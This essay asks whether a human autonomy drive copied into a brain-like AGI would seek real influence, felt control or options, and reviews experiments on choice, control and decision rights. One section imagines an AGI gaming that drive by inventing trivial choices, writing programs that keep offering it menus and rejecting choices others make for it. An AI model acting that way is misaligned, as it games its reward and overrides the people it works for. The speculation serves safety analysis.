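# Whether a copied human autonomy drive would seek real influence or the felt sense of control

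## Three things a drive for control could aim at

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of things human intelligence can do. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that would learn and acquire its motives on the same principles as the human brain. Some researchers who expect it to be built propose giving it a selection of the innate drives that make humans care about anything at all. One of those may be an autonomy drive, the urge to decide and act for oneself. An AI with a copy of this drive might try to gain real influence over the world, or it might settle for the feeling of influence, or for having plenty of options and using few of them. Despite the large literature on the human drive, it is less clear than one would expect which of these it aims at.

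### A learner and a source of reward

Much of the thinking about brain-like AGI comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), which announces a revision of his series of posts on the subject, describes the human brain as running a version of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have yet to invent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes to collect more reward in future. The model-based kind also learns to predict its surroundings and compares plans before it acts. Programmers write the reward function, the code that determines what earns reward and how much.

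Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which he estimates makes up more than 90% of the brain, includes the cortex, the striatum (a region deep in the forebrain involved in reward and choosing actions), the hippocampus and the cerebellum. It produces almost nothing useful at birth and acquires knowledge and skills over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, has wiring largely fixed by genes, and it issues the rewards that the learning subsystem learns from. An innate drive is one term in this built-in reward function. For example, pain lowers the reward, and eating when hungry raises it.

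On this account, every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from those rewards. One of Byrnes's reasons comes from AI. If the reward function of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, always returned zero, the program would act at random forever, and learning alone would never lead it to fight for a cause. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, which explains his theory to a general audience, makes the same argument from biology. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

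Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides think that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules, and Byrnes expects them to reject his claim that it learns from scratch. The Asterisk essay calls his theory "far from validated in its details". It does cite a 2023 paper in *Nature* that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, but one might expect that of any region with many old and specialised jobs. Byrnes also doubts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will scale to general intelligence. Many AI researchers think that they might, and if so his account of the brain is of little use for predicting generally intelligent machines. For the question about autonomy, though, the theory only has to be right that the machine contains a powerful learner and that a separate,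 much simpler mechanism rewards it.

The main reason to copy human drives into such a machine is that its developers have to write the reward function, and nobody knows what to write. Byrnes expects that the wrong code would produce an AGI callously indifferent to whether people live or die. Humans at least sometimes grow up to be kind, so whatever makes them kind is an obvious place to look. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, has pointed to maternal instinct, which lets a baby steer a far more capable mother. Neither Byrnes nor the Asterisk essay recommends faithfully copying every human drive, and Byrnes would leave out the lust for power, for example.

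An AI could still end up with an autonomy drive. Nobody has fully mapped the circuits behind human social drives, so a developer who copies the wanted ones may copy others too. A developer might also include the drive on purpose, because it helps a beginner learn. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) describes a fundamental drive to influence one's surroundings by one's own actions, which psychologists call effectance motivation, and credits it with enabling people to deal effectively with the world. An infant AI that found it rewarding to make things happen would practise doing so. Both routes are guesses, and so, to some extent, is the idea that humans have an innate autonomy drive, meaning a distinct term in the brain's reward function.

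### What psychologists mean by a need for control

*The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) sets out self-determination theory, which holds that people have innate psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, or close ties with others. Autonomy in this theory means endorsing what one does rather than being independent. Deci and Ryan (2008) count an action as autonomous if a person does it for its own sake or for an outside reason that she has made her own.

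*Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010) makes the bolder biological claim that people are born with a need for control and do not merely pick it up from societies that prize freedom. Part of its evidence is that four-month-old babies who had learned that their action brought a reward became upset when experimenters broke the connection, even though the rewards kept coming. It also reports that captive animals pace less, play together more and have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol when they gain access to an extra part of their enclosure. Restraining a rodent without hurting it is enough to raise its heart rate and give it stomach ulcers.

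All of this evidence fits an inborn need but doesn't prove one. A baby has already learned a lot by four months. Any creature that predicts its surroundings may also dislike it when a prediction fails. The captive animals gained space as well as choice.

The rat experiments in the review are more revealing because they separate control from the brain's registration of control. Maier and colleagues found that rats show the usual signs of stress when they face a shock they cannot escape, but not when they can escape it. The difference depends on the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. When the experimenters inactivated that region, rats that could escape reacted as though they could not. Stimulating it during inescapable shocks reduced the stress response. Brain activity can apparently reduce stress as control does, even when the rat has no control.

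Despite findings like that, Leotti and colleagues use "control" and "perception of control" interchangeably. They begin with the *belief* that one can control one's surroundings, which they call essential for well-being, and conclude that the desire to exercise control is paramount for survival. In a box of key terms they list Albert Bandura's self-efficacy, Julian Rotter's locus of control, Ellen Langer's illusion of control and Deci and Ryan's autonomy, and they write that the theories behind these terms "largely address the same underlying phenomenon". But Langer's illusion is, by definition, a sense of control that one doesn't have, such as the sense that a lottery ticket has better odds if you picked the numbers yourself.

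The review separates the desire for control from the perception of having it. It also reports that perceived control can help people through unpleasant events even when they have no true control, or have it but never use it. It leaves open whether people desire control itself or the perception of it.

Leotti and colleagues treat choice as part of the same idea, since choosing is how people exercise control. Yet they also cite a healthcare study of 823 people in which 95.6% called having choices extremely important and only 30.3% said the same of making them. They argue that a patient who leaves the decision to her doctor still exercises control, because she chose to abstain. That may be right, but if deciding and declining to decide both count as control, it is hard to see what behaviour could be evidence against a need for control.

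Later writing shifts between meanings in the same way. *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics* (2020) starts with the subjective belief of being in control, then discusses exerting control, which it says requires choice, and within two paragraphs reaches the idea that having choices is valuable in itself. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions…*, Leotti explains that people would evolve to find choice rewarding "since the perception of control is so adaptive". That explanation combines a benefit to ancestors, something the brain rewards and a feeling.

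M. Ena Inesi and her coauthors suspected that a single need for personal control lay behind both the desire for power and the desire for choice. They found that people who lack power want choice more, and that people with an abundance of choice strive less for power, as the Association for Psychological Science describes in *It's All About Control*. If a machine had a need that either more options or authority over people could satisfy, that would matter a great deal, and it would help to know what the two have in common.

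### A room with four buttons

Suppose a woman is in a room with four buttons and four lights. Her *option set* is the set of actions open to her, whether or not she takes them. Her *causal influence* is the difference her actions make to what happens. Her *felt control* is the internal signal or belief that she is in control, which she can have without any influence.

In version one of the room, she has four buttons to press, each button turns on its own light, and after a few tries she feels in control. All three things the drive could aim at are present, so watching her enjoy herself would not show which one she enjoys. The three also occur together in most of ordinary life, which is probably why psychologists have not needed terms that distinguish them more finely.

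In version two, all four buttons work the same light. She has as many options as before if we count the actions she can take, but only two, light and no light, if we count their results, as the measure called empowerment does. Her causal influence has shrunk because her choice among the buttons changes nothing, though she still determines whether the light comes on. Her felt control stays high if it depends on something happening whenever she acts, but if it depends on different actions having different results, it drops once she has tried a second button.

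In version three, the buttons connect to nothing, but the right light comes on at every press because somebody predicted her presses perfectly and programmed the lights the day before. If she had pressed the red button instead of the blue one, the blue light would still have come on. She still has four buttons to choose from, but no influence over the lights. As long as the prediction holds, her felt sense of control is the same as in version one.

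Whether she has any influence depends on how the trick works. If a hidden attendant watched her hands and switched on the matching light, she would still affect the lights through the attendant, but only as long as the attendant kept responding to her presses.

| Version of the room | Option set | Causal influence | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: each button works its own light | Four buttons | Over whether a light comes on, and which | Present |
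| Two: all buttons work the same light | Four buttons | Over whether the light comes on, but the choice of button makes no difference | Strong or weak, depending on what produces the feeling |
| Three: the buttons connect to nothing, and the lights match each press | Four buttons | None | Present |

Someone who cares about influence should prefer version one to version three once she knows how both work, and should give up something to get it. Someone who cares about her option set should object if three of the buttons disappear, even if she has never pressed them. The prediction for someone who cares about felt control depends on what felt control is. If it is a belief, she will lose it once she learns how the programme behind version three works, and she will want to leave the room or forget what she has learned. If it is a cruder signal that fires whenever a light follows a press, it may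 continue even then, and nothing in the signal itself gives her a reason to leave.

### Evolved function, trigger and learned desire

The word "aim" is also ambiguous. The aim of the autonomy drive could mean its evolved function, which is whatever it secured for our ancestors that led natural selection to keep it. It could mean the drive's trigger, which is the condition inside the agent that makes the drive issue reward. Or it could mean the learned desire, which is what the agent comes to want and plan for after the drive has trained it.

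The answers clearly differ for sweet things. A taste for sweetness helped our ancestors find energy. A chemical reaction on the tongue triggers it, and saccharin sets off that reaction just as sugar does. But an adult may want the almond cake from a particular bakery and reject saccharin.

Function and trigger differ for a general reason. According to the Asterisk essay, a brain that rewarded only survival and reproduction would teach an animal too late, because an animal that needed the lesson would already be dead or have failed to mate. So the steering subsystem rewards intermediate things such as food, warmth and play. Its circuits contain no concept of a colleague or of respect, since those concepts form in the learning subsystem, among neurons whose position the genes cannot specify in advance. Presumably the steering circuits contain no concept of autonomy either.

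It follows that no hard-wired circuit could reward influence itself. It could reward only a sign of influence available inside the head, such as a sensation arriving just as the brain had predicted from its own action. In version three of the room, where the buttons connect to nothing, that sign is still present at every press. So the drive could have evolved because it produced real influence, since ancestors who merely felt in control would have gone hungry, even if felt control is what triggers the reward. The trigger could also be an internal estimate of how many actions are open, which might better fit the distress of the restrained rodents. But that estimate would also be a signal in the brain, and it too could be wrong.

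The part about function is also open to argument. Leotti and colleagues suggest that people who did not believe they could get results would have little incentive to face even a slight challenge. They note that healthy people overestimate their control in games of chance, that depressed people judge it more accurately, and that extreme overestimates lead to dangerous risk-taking. If they are right, some of the benefit to our ancestors came from the belief itself, even where it overstated their control, because it kept them trying. Influence would still be the ultimate benefit in many cases, but this weakens the assumption that selection would have made the feeling as accurate as possible.

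The learned desire may be for something else. A girl who has been rewarded in small ways for years for making things happen may grow up wanting her own workshop, or independence for her country. She plans for the workshop, not for the signal that trained her, and she might refuse version three of the room even though her trigger would respond to it. Another child with the same drive might come to want the feeling for its own sake, because what a child learns to want from a reward depends on what the child thinks the reward is for.

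Evidence about one of these questions is easily mistaken for evidence about another. The healthcare study recorded what adults want after a lifetime of learning. Stimulating a rat's prefrontal cortex gives only indirect evidence about the trigger, because the experimenters measured relief from stress, while a drive works by reward. The study of four-month-old babies comes closest to showing the drive before much learning has shaped it. But when the experimenters broke the connection, the babies lost their influence over the reward and presumably any sense of control they had, so their distress doesn't show which of the two they missed.

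## People and animals who prefer a choice that gains them nothing

In some experiments, the reward is the same whether or not the subject gets to choose. Subjects who still prefer to choose may want options for their own sake. Or they may take the offer of a choice as a sign that they will have some control, as it usually is outside the laboratory.

Psychologists have tested this preference in animals as well as people. Voss and Homzie had rats first decide whether to go on to a choice between two actions or to a single compulsory one, and concluded that choice has value in itself. S. Suzuki ran further experiments in 1997 and 1999, and the macaques in the 1999 experiment picked the free choice more often when it included more good alternatives. Pigeons seem less drawn to choice. In a 1981 experiment by Hayes and colleagues, they skipped the choice and went straight to a large, delayed reward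 when the alternative, a small, immediate one, wasn't worth having.

A monkey's preference for having a choice may be a sensible habit from the wild, where a second source of food is useful when the first runs out. Experimenters cannot tell the monkey that two routes in the laboratory are equally rewarding. Hutchinson's *Is more choice always desirable?* treats it as an open question whether animals always prefer more choice. Experimenters can at least ask people what they believe about the odds.

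### Two keys that paid the same

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, scanned people's brains while showing them a cue at the start of each trial. One cue meant that the participant would choose between two keys, and another meant that she would have to accept the computer's choice. She could win money either way, with the same chances whichever key she or the computer picked.

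Participants liked the choice cue more than the no-choice cue. Anticipating a choice also produced more activity in the striatum, particularly in its lower part, the ventral striatum, which plays a role in emotion and motivation. So being offered a choice seems to be pleasant in itself. But according to the Association for Psychological Science, participants also tended to think that they controlled their winnings when they chose, although they did not. Either the option of a second key or this illusion of control could have made the cue attractive.

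Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019), in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, point out a further weakness in the original design, which did not clearly separate the brain's response to the cue from its response to the reward that followed. They tested 122 healthy people (median age 62) on a modified version with a variable delay between the selection and the outcome. The choice cue again produced more activity in the striatum, and also in the insula and other parts of the cortex.

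In a questionnaire afterwards, 93% of these participants preferred making their own choices. In the modified version, one card gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. To try to even out the winnings, the computer copied each participant's selections three trials later, but the median participant won only 0.62 points on no-choice trials for every point on choice trials. Romaniuk and colleagues adjusted the brain results for this difference, but the questionnaire answers may partly reflect the higher winnings from choosing.

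### What people give up in order to choose

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) measured how much reward people would give up to have a choice. Its 94 participants played a computer game with two stages. In the first, they picked either "free" or "forced". If they picked free, they then chose between two abstract pictures, each with its own chance of producing a reward, shown as a large green euro sign. If they picked forced, they had to select the picture that the computer marked. They had already learned how often each picture produced a reward in a training phase with equal numbers of free and forced trials.

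One group of 58 people did the first experiment, and another group of 36 did the other two. The table gives the chance of a reward in each block of trials and how often people picked the free option. In the third experiment, the computer sometimes replaced the picture a participant selected with the other one.

| Experiment | Forced picture pays | The two free pictures pay | Trials with a swap | People pick free |
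|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% and 50% | None | 65% |
| First | 75% | 75% and 25% | None | 62% |
| First | 100% | 100% and 0% | None | 66% |
| Second | 75% | 75% and 25% | None | 68% |
| Second | 85% | 75% and 25% | None | 49% |
| Second | 95% | 75% and 25% | None | 39% |
| Third | 75% | 75% and 75% | None | 69% |
| Third | 75% | 75% and 75% | 15% | About 67% |
| Third | 75% | 75% and 75% | 30% | About 64% |

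In the most informative block of the first experiment, rewards did not depend on chance. The forced picture always gave a reward, as did one of the free pictures, while the other never did. Choosing could gain participants nothing and risked a mistake, and occasional mistakes did reduce rewards after a free choice to 98.9%. People still picked free on about two trials in three. Curiosity is a poor explanation, since they had learned which picture gave the reward and almost always selected it. The tendency to think better of something after choosing it also explains little, because it seems to happen only when the alternatives are close in value.

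In the second experiment, the better free picture gave a reward 75% of the time throughout, while the forced picture's reward rate rose from block to block, so choosing freely came to mean fewer rewards. Munuera and colleagues estimate that the average participant would have been indifferent between free and forced when the forced picture gave a reward 88% of the time. By that estimate, people would give up about 13 rewards in every 100 trials to choose for themselves. Even when the forced picture gave a reward 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 participants sometimes picked free. They knew roughly what they were giving up, because their estimates of the odds were fairly accurate. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) found in *The intrinsic value of choice* that people also pay to make a decision themselves rather than leave it to someone else.

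People might give up much less reward for a choice if the stakes were real. The euro signs did not convert into cash. Every participant received 40 euros, although the experimenters had described ten of those euros as a bonus for performing all the trials correctly. Munuera and colleagues accept that a large enough sum of real money for each reward would probably abolish the preference in most people.

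### A bonus for whatever one has chosen

To explain why some participants sought choices and others avoided them, Munuera and colleagues fitted reinforcement-learning models to each person's decisions. These models keep a running estimate of what each option is worth and adjust it after every outcome. The researchers made two additions to the standard version. One was a free-choice bonus, a fixed amount that the model adds to rewards obtained by choosing freely. The other was a degree of pessimism about one's own future choices:

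value of picking free = β × (value of the better picture) + (1 − β) × (value of the worse picture)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. A person with a β of 1 considers only the better picture. Suppose someone has a β of 0.8 and no bonus. If both free pictures pay half the time, picking free is worth 0.5 to her, the same as a forced picture that pays half the time. If one free picture always pays and the other never does, picking free is worth 0.8, while a forced picture that always pays is worth 1. She will tend to avoid the choice even if she would never select the bad picture.

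In the first experiment, 41 of the 58 participants preferred free choice overall, and the best model for 33 of them included the bonus for choosing. The pessimistic model fitted 16 participants best, but for 14 of them it also had to include the bonus. Apparently a person can like choosing and still avoid choices because she worries about getting them wrong.

The averages in the table hide this split. A participant's choice had no effect on her chance of a reward when both free pictures gave rewards half the time, but it fully determined the outcome when one picture always gave a reward and the other never did. The average preference for free choice hardly changed between these conditions, because the pessimists became less keen on choosing while the other participants became keener. That is what one would expect if most people like a choice more when it matters, although rewards were also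 more frequent in the blocks where it mattered more.

A simpler model, in which people have a fixed preference for the free option that doesn't affect what they learn, fitted worse than the bonus model. This difference bears on what the drive aims at. In the bonus model, the bonus comes with the result of a person's own choice and raises her estimate of the picture she chose. She gets no bonus just for having a second picture available. If the brain does something similar, it rewards results that follow from choosing, and having options is only a precondition. But a good fit to people's decisions is weak evidence about how their brains produce them. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus is hard to distinguish from a tendency to learn at different speeds from good and bad results.

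### When the computer swaps the pictures

Every picture in the third experiment gave a reward 75% of the time, so a participant's choices could not change her chance of a reward. She could influence only which picture the computer selected, and the swaps weakened that influence. In the block with the most swaps, she got the left picture 70% of the time when she chose it and 30% of the time when she chose the right one. Her choice therefore changed the chance of getting the left picture by 40 percentage points, compared with 100 when there were no swaps. Swaps were just as common after forced selections, so she could not avoid them by giving up the choice.

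When swaps were more common, participants were less likely to switch to free after a forced trial, but they picked free again after a free trial as often as before. The overall share of free picks fell by 5.4 percentage points between the block without swaps and the block with the most, a drop that could easily be chance (p = 0.298).

Every block offered two pictures to choose from, so the swaps should have made no difference if people valued only having options. The reduced switching therefore suggests that the drive isn't only for options, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 36 people and one part of their behaviour. The experiment also fits poorly with the view that people want a choice only for the influence it gives them, since most of the preference survived when influence over the picture fell by more than half. A swap rate of 50% would have been a cleaner test, because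 the choice would then have had no effect on the picture.

Participants normally stayed with a picture that had just brought a reward and were more likely to leave one that had not. When the computer had swapped the picture, they tended to make the same choice again whether or not a reward had followed. Munuera and colleagues suggest that participants were trying to hold on to their control, much as people who feel powerless press buttons that do nothing. They also mention the possibility that participants were testing the same choice again before drawing any conclusion.

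### Choices between equals

Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, ran four experiments in which choosing often gained people nothing. Students played a video game in which they fought aliens with blasters, which they charged by pressing a key rapidly. Easy blasters needed 11 to 20 presses and hard ones 21 to 30. The players had to learn from experience which colours were easy and which were hard.

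In the first experiment, nobody had a choice, and the 36 players came to like the easy blasters and dislike the hard ones. In the second, 34 players sometimes chose between two easy blasters and sometimes had to use the only one offered, which was also easy. They liked the blasters equally in both cases, and charged them in time on 94% of trials with a choice and 95% without. The third experiment added hard blasters, but each choice was still between two easy blasters or two hard ones. Effort affected how much players liked the blasters and how often they charged them in time, but having a choice affected neither.

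The fourth experiment added choices between an easy blaster and a hard one, which could save players work. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues report that once players had experienced these choices, choices between equal options also increased their motivation, which they had not done before. The liking ratings still showed no benefit.

This doesn't directly contradict Leotti and Delgado, because their participants rated the cue that promised a choice, while these players rated the blasters. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues also suspect that the effort masked a small pleasure, and they cite experiments in which the possibility of losing money made choosing less enjoyable. Having too many options can also make choice unwelcome, an effect called choice overload, although *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* (2008) notes that only a few studies have found strong instances of it.

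### Options, a cue for control, or the act of choosing

*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* suggests that the appeal of choice could lead people to seek out situations that give them actual control. On this view, choice appeals to people as a cue for control, because the two have usually gone together in their own lives or in those of their ancestors. It can still appeal to them when it gives them no control.

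The blaster game supports the cue reading best, since choices between equal options became more appealing through association with choices that mattered. Leotti and Delgado's results also fit it, because their participants tended to believe that choosing gave them control. The persistent preference in the swapping experiment fits less well. If a cue repeatedly signals more control than people actually get, one would expect its appeal to fade, but people kept picking the free option at a steady rate throughout each block. A taste for options in themselves would easily explain this, as would an inborn response to the cue that experience barely alters.

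In *Choosing to choose or not* (Shoval, Karsh and Eitam, 2022), 107 students opened 50 boxes they chose themselves and 50 that a computer chose. Both sets gave the same sequence of points. For a final round, 81% preferred to choose for themselves. The more students had enjoyed choosing compared with not choosing, the more likely they were to want to choose again. The number of points they thought they had won made no difference to this preference.

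Before the students had tried both arrangements, those who chose their own boxes enjoyed the task more than those who did not (6.6 against 5.2 on a nine-point scale), but they did not report significantly more control. If felt control made choosing pleasant, the students apparently did not notice it. A repeat with 56 students gave the same pattern, but in a later experiment with 199 students, even the early difference in enjoyment did not appear.

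Shoval and colleagues also found that people's desire to choose was much weaker when they had an unrelated mental task to do at the same time. They argue that a preference built up over a lifetime should survive a few minutes of distraction, so part of the pleasure must come from the process of choosing. Distraction doesn't change the options available, so the result also counts against the idea that people simply like having options. But distraction makes choosing harder, and people may have been avoiding the effort.

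None of these experiments let people keep a choice open without ever making it. Anyone who picked the free-choice option then had to choose, so it is hard to say whether people value options in themselves. In the healthcare study, far more people valued having choices than making them, which suggests that people can value the one without the other. The idea that choice appeals as a cue to control explains more of the results than a taste for options does, provided that the cue can keep much of its appeal when the control turns out to be slight.

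### A machine with a thousand menus

Suppose a developer copied the autonomy drive into a brain-like AGI, with a fixed trigger that rewarded the AGI whenever it had two or more actions to choose between. Office work would offer many such choices, including fonts, file names and the order in which to answer emails. In Munuera and colleagues' second experiment, people gave up 0.13 of an ordinary reward per trial. If each trivial choice were worth that much to the AGI, eight font menus would be worth slightly more than finishing a task that earned one ordinary reward.

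A capable learner with this drive would presumably notice that trivial choices could satisfy it. It might split jobs into as many small decisions as possible, ask to decide details that its user would leave at the default settings, or write a program that kept offering it menus. None of this requires real influence over anything important. The machine would be an exasperating assistant, and it might object to losing menu options it never used.

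If the trigger learned from experience, choices could presumably lose their appeal as well as gain it. In the blaster game, they seemed to gain it from an association with control. After a thousand font menus that changed nothing relevant to its goals, the machine would get little from the next one and would start looking for choices with visible effects. Those choices might give it real influence or only seem to.

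Munuera and colleagues' bonus adds to the rewards that follow from one's own choices, so a machine with that bonus would overrate its own decisions compared with equally good ones that others had made for it. If its bonus were as large as the average participant's, it would reject somebody else's choice unless it expected about 17% more reward from that choice than from its own.

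## People who pay to make a difference

To test whether people value influence rather than options, an experimenter has to keep the number of options the same and vary how much the choice between them matters. *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) did this with imaginary slot machines. In other studies, people could pay real money for the right to make a decision, and they paid more than the decision could earn them.

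### How much two actions differ

Mistry and Liljeholm measure influence by instrumental divergence, the degree to which the available actions differ in the outcomes they tend to produce. Suppose one slot machine gives a blue token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time, while another gives a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time. In the order blue, green, red, their probabilities are P₁ = (0.7, 0, 0.3) and P₂ = (0, 0.7, 0.3). The instrumental divergence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two distributions, which compares each of them with their average, M = (0.35, 0.35, 0.3):

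divergence = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂[P₁(o) / M(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂[P₂(o) / M(o)]

Each sum runs over the three colours, o. For the first machine, blue contributes 0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.35), which is 0.7. Green contributes nothing because the machine never produces it, and red contributes nothing because log₂(0.3 / 0.3) is 0. The second machine's sum is also 0.7, so the divergence is 0.7 bits. If somebody tossed a coin to pick the machine and showed you only the token, you could name the machine 70% of the time, but a red token wouldn't help you identify it.

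Two machines with identical probabilities have a divergence of 0, because each set of probabilities equals their average. The divergence among the four buttons in the room is 2 bits when each controls a different light and 0 when they all control the same one.

An animal has good reason to care about this difference. If one path leads to food and another to water, the animal can get whichever it needs, but if both lead to food, having two paths doesn't help when it is thirsty.

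### Rooms with two slot machines

In the first experiment, 24 students at the University of California, Irvine practised on four machines, two with each set of odds, until they could state the odds of each machine fairly accurately. At the start of every block they picked a "room" with two machines and could use only those two for the next six plays. Some rooms had two machines with different odds (0.7 bits) and others had two with the same odds (0 bits). In the main comparison, blue and green tokens were worth two imaginary dollars and red ones were worth one, so every machine averaged $1.70 a play.

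The students preferred the rooms with different machines, picking them at an average rate about one standard deviation above the 50% that indifference would produce (p < 0.001). The number of options can't explain this preference, because every room had two machines. Annoyance at a computer that overrules one's choice may affect experiments that compare free with forced choices, but it can't explain the preference here, because the students chose the machine themselves in both kinds of room.

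But a room with different machines also produced three colours of token instead of two, so players might have chosen it for the variety. Mistry and Liljeholm cite experiments by Ayal and Zakay in which people preferred a more varied set of bets even when it was worth less. So in a second experiment, with another 24 students, one of the two rooms was always "self-play" and the other "auto-play", in which the computer alternated between the two machines. Alternating produces as much variety as a player could get, so anyone who wanted variety should have picked the room with different machines no matter who was playing.

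The students picked that room more often when they could play it themselves. They were indifferent when the computer would play it and the alternative was to play two identical machines themselves. In principle, a taste for variety and an equally strong taste for playing could have cancelled out to produce that indifference. The choice between two rooms with the same divergence avoids this problem because both offer the same variety. Students preferred self-play more strongly when both rooms had different machines than when both had identical ones (p = 0.039). If they had simply enjoyed pressing buttons, or having two buttons to press, the preference should have been equally strong in both cases.

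The evidence is from 24 people and the effect is modest, but it fits a preference for influence better than a preference for options. How much influence people need is less clear. By the same measure, the swaps in Munuera and colleagues' experiment cut the divergence between the two pictures from 1 bit to about 0.12 bits, yet most of the preference for choosing remained.

### Influence that might come in useful

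The students may have wanted influence only because it could earn them more. About every fourth block, the values of the tokens changed, always after the students had committed to a room. Suppose blue fell to $1, green stayed at $2 and red rose to $3. A play would then be worth an average of $1.60 in a room with two blue machines and $2.30 in a room with two green ones. A student with one of each could always play the green machine and expect $2.30. Picking different machines therefore protected students against a change in values without lowering their expected earnings.

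Mistry and Liljeholm value the mixed room at $1.95 in this situation, the average of its two machines, and suggest that students gave up money for divergence. But students didn't have to play the worse machine, so the room could be worth more than that average. The same objection applies to the second experiment, where only students who played for themselves could switch to the better machine.

But the dollars were imaginary, and when every machine was worth the same, the two kinds of room paid almost the same ($10.84 and $10.72 a block). Mistry and Liljeholm accept that the preference might have shrunk or disappeared if the values had stayed fixed. They also suggest that it might be a stable habit, because what people want changes all the time outside the laboratory. Either way, preferring influence because it might be useful is weaker than preferring it for its own sake. To show the stronger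 preference, people would have to give something up for influence.

### Paying to keep a decision

People did give up real money in the experiment on delegation by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. Fifty people first spent 120 trials choosing between pairs of coloured shapes and looking for a rule to identify the better one. There was no rule, and they succeeded on a random half of the trials. In one block they won £10 for success and nothing for failure, and in the other they lost £10 for failure and nothing for success.

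They then faced new pairs of shapes, and on each trial they could choose for themselves or delegate to an "advisor", a computer algorithm. The screen showed how often the advisor was right and the fee it would charge for a correct choice. In the block where participants could win money, they could expect £8 a trial by delegating to a free advisor that was right 80% of the time, and £5 by choosing for themselves. The average result of ten randomly selected trials counted towards their pay.

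Half the advisors were worth more than the participants' own choices, but participants delegated on only 29% of trials. When delegating would have paid better, they kept the decision 47% of the time in the block with gains. When keeping the decision would have paid better, they delegated only 5% of the time. The average participant was equally likely to delegate or keep the decision when the advisor was worth £8.15, so she would give up £3.15 to make the choice herself.

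Overconfidence explains part of this, since participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time. After correcting for how accurate each person thought they were, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues put the premium at £2.50.

People delegated just as rarely in the block where they could only lose as in the block with gains, even though delegating would have let them blame somebody else for a loss. The premium in the block with losses was £4.18, or £3.53 after the correction, and the difference from the block with gains could be due to chance.

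Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that participants knew they were paying. The advisor's terms were on the screen, and participants' average estimate of how often they had delegated correctly was close to the truth. People who delegated better also tended to give higher estimates, though the correlations were modest (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains, the second just short of statistical significance). This is decent evidence that participants knew how often they made mistakes, but weaker evidence that they knew which kind of mistake they were making, because someone can know that a quarter of her decisions were mistakes without knowing that nearly all of them came from keeping control.

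The correction for overconfidence is also incomplete. Participants gave one estimate of their accuracy for the whole task, but they saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. A participant who expected to be right 57% of the time overall might have felt almost certain about a particular pair and kept that decision because they expected to earn more by doing so.

More importantly, the participants had no skill to exercise. No rule connected the shapes with success, so choosing one shape over the other did not improve their odds. They paid for influence they believed, or at least hoped, they had. The experimenters also showed no outcomes during the delegation stage, so the premium cannot have depended on watching a win follow each choice, though 120 earlier trials with visible outcomes may have built up the habit.

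### Keeping other people out

Economists usually value a decision right, the authority to make a decision, by the results it brings. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people also value it for its own sake. In their experiment, a principal could keep a decision that affected both her and an agent, or leave it to the agent. According to Neri and Rommeswinkel's summary in *Decision Rights* (2018), principals valued keeping the decision beyond the results it brought, and valued it more when the stakes were higher and when the two players' interests were more closely aligned.

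Munuera and colleagues thought that enough real money would probably eliminate the preference for choosing, but in Bartling and colleagues' experiment the extra value that principals placed on control grew with the stakes, at least over the range tested. If principals had kept control only because they feared that the agent would choose badly for them, they should have cared less about it when the agent wanted much the same thing, and they didn't. Bartling and colleagues also argue against risk aversion and an illusion of control as explanations, but acknowledge that their experiment can't separate a wish to affect the other person from a dislike of being affected by that person.

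To separate these motives, Neri and Rommeswinkel define each by cause and effect. A person has freedom if her own preferences influence what happens to her, and power if they influence what happens to somebody else. She experiences interference if somebody else's preferences influence what happens to her. Their measures of all three resemble instrumental divergence, but use preferences in place of actions. If she is equally likely to prefer either of two cards and always gets the one she prefers, she has one bit of freedom.

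In the experiment, 244 people at the University of Cologne played a card game in pairs for real money. On the first player's side, one of two cards was green and the other was red, with green worth, for example, 75 points to her and red 25. The backs of the cards showed the second player's colours, which were independent of hers, and neither player could see the other's side. If the second player chose the card, he would naturally take the one that was green for him, so she had an equal chance of getting green or red.

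Before she saw the colours, the first player bid for the right to choose. The computer then drew a price at random. If her bid was at least that high, she paid the price and made the choice. Otherwise, the second player chose. Under this rule, her best bid was exactly what the right was worth to her. With 75 points for green and 25 for red, it was worth 25 points to somebody who didn't mind risk, because it removed an even chance of losing 50 points. A cautious player would bid more, so Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated each player's caution from a separate set of choices between sure payments and lotteries. Even allowing for this caution, they found that players overbid by about 20% of the difference between the good and bad payoffs, or roughly 90 euro cents on average.

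In half the rounds, the second player received 70 points whichever card the first player chose, so winning gave her no power over him. She bid about the same in these rounds as in the others. In another version, which 62 of the participants played, her box had only one card, and it was green on her side. Winning stopped the second player from determining her payoff but left her with nothing to choose. The players overbid about as much for the single card as for the choice between two.

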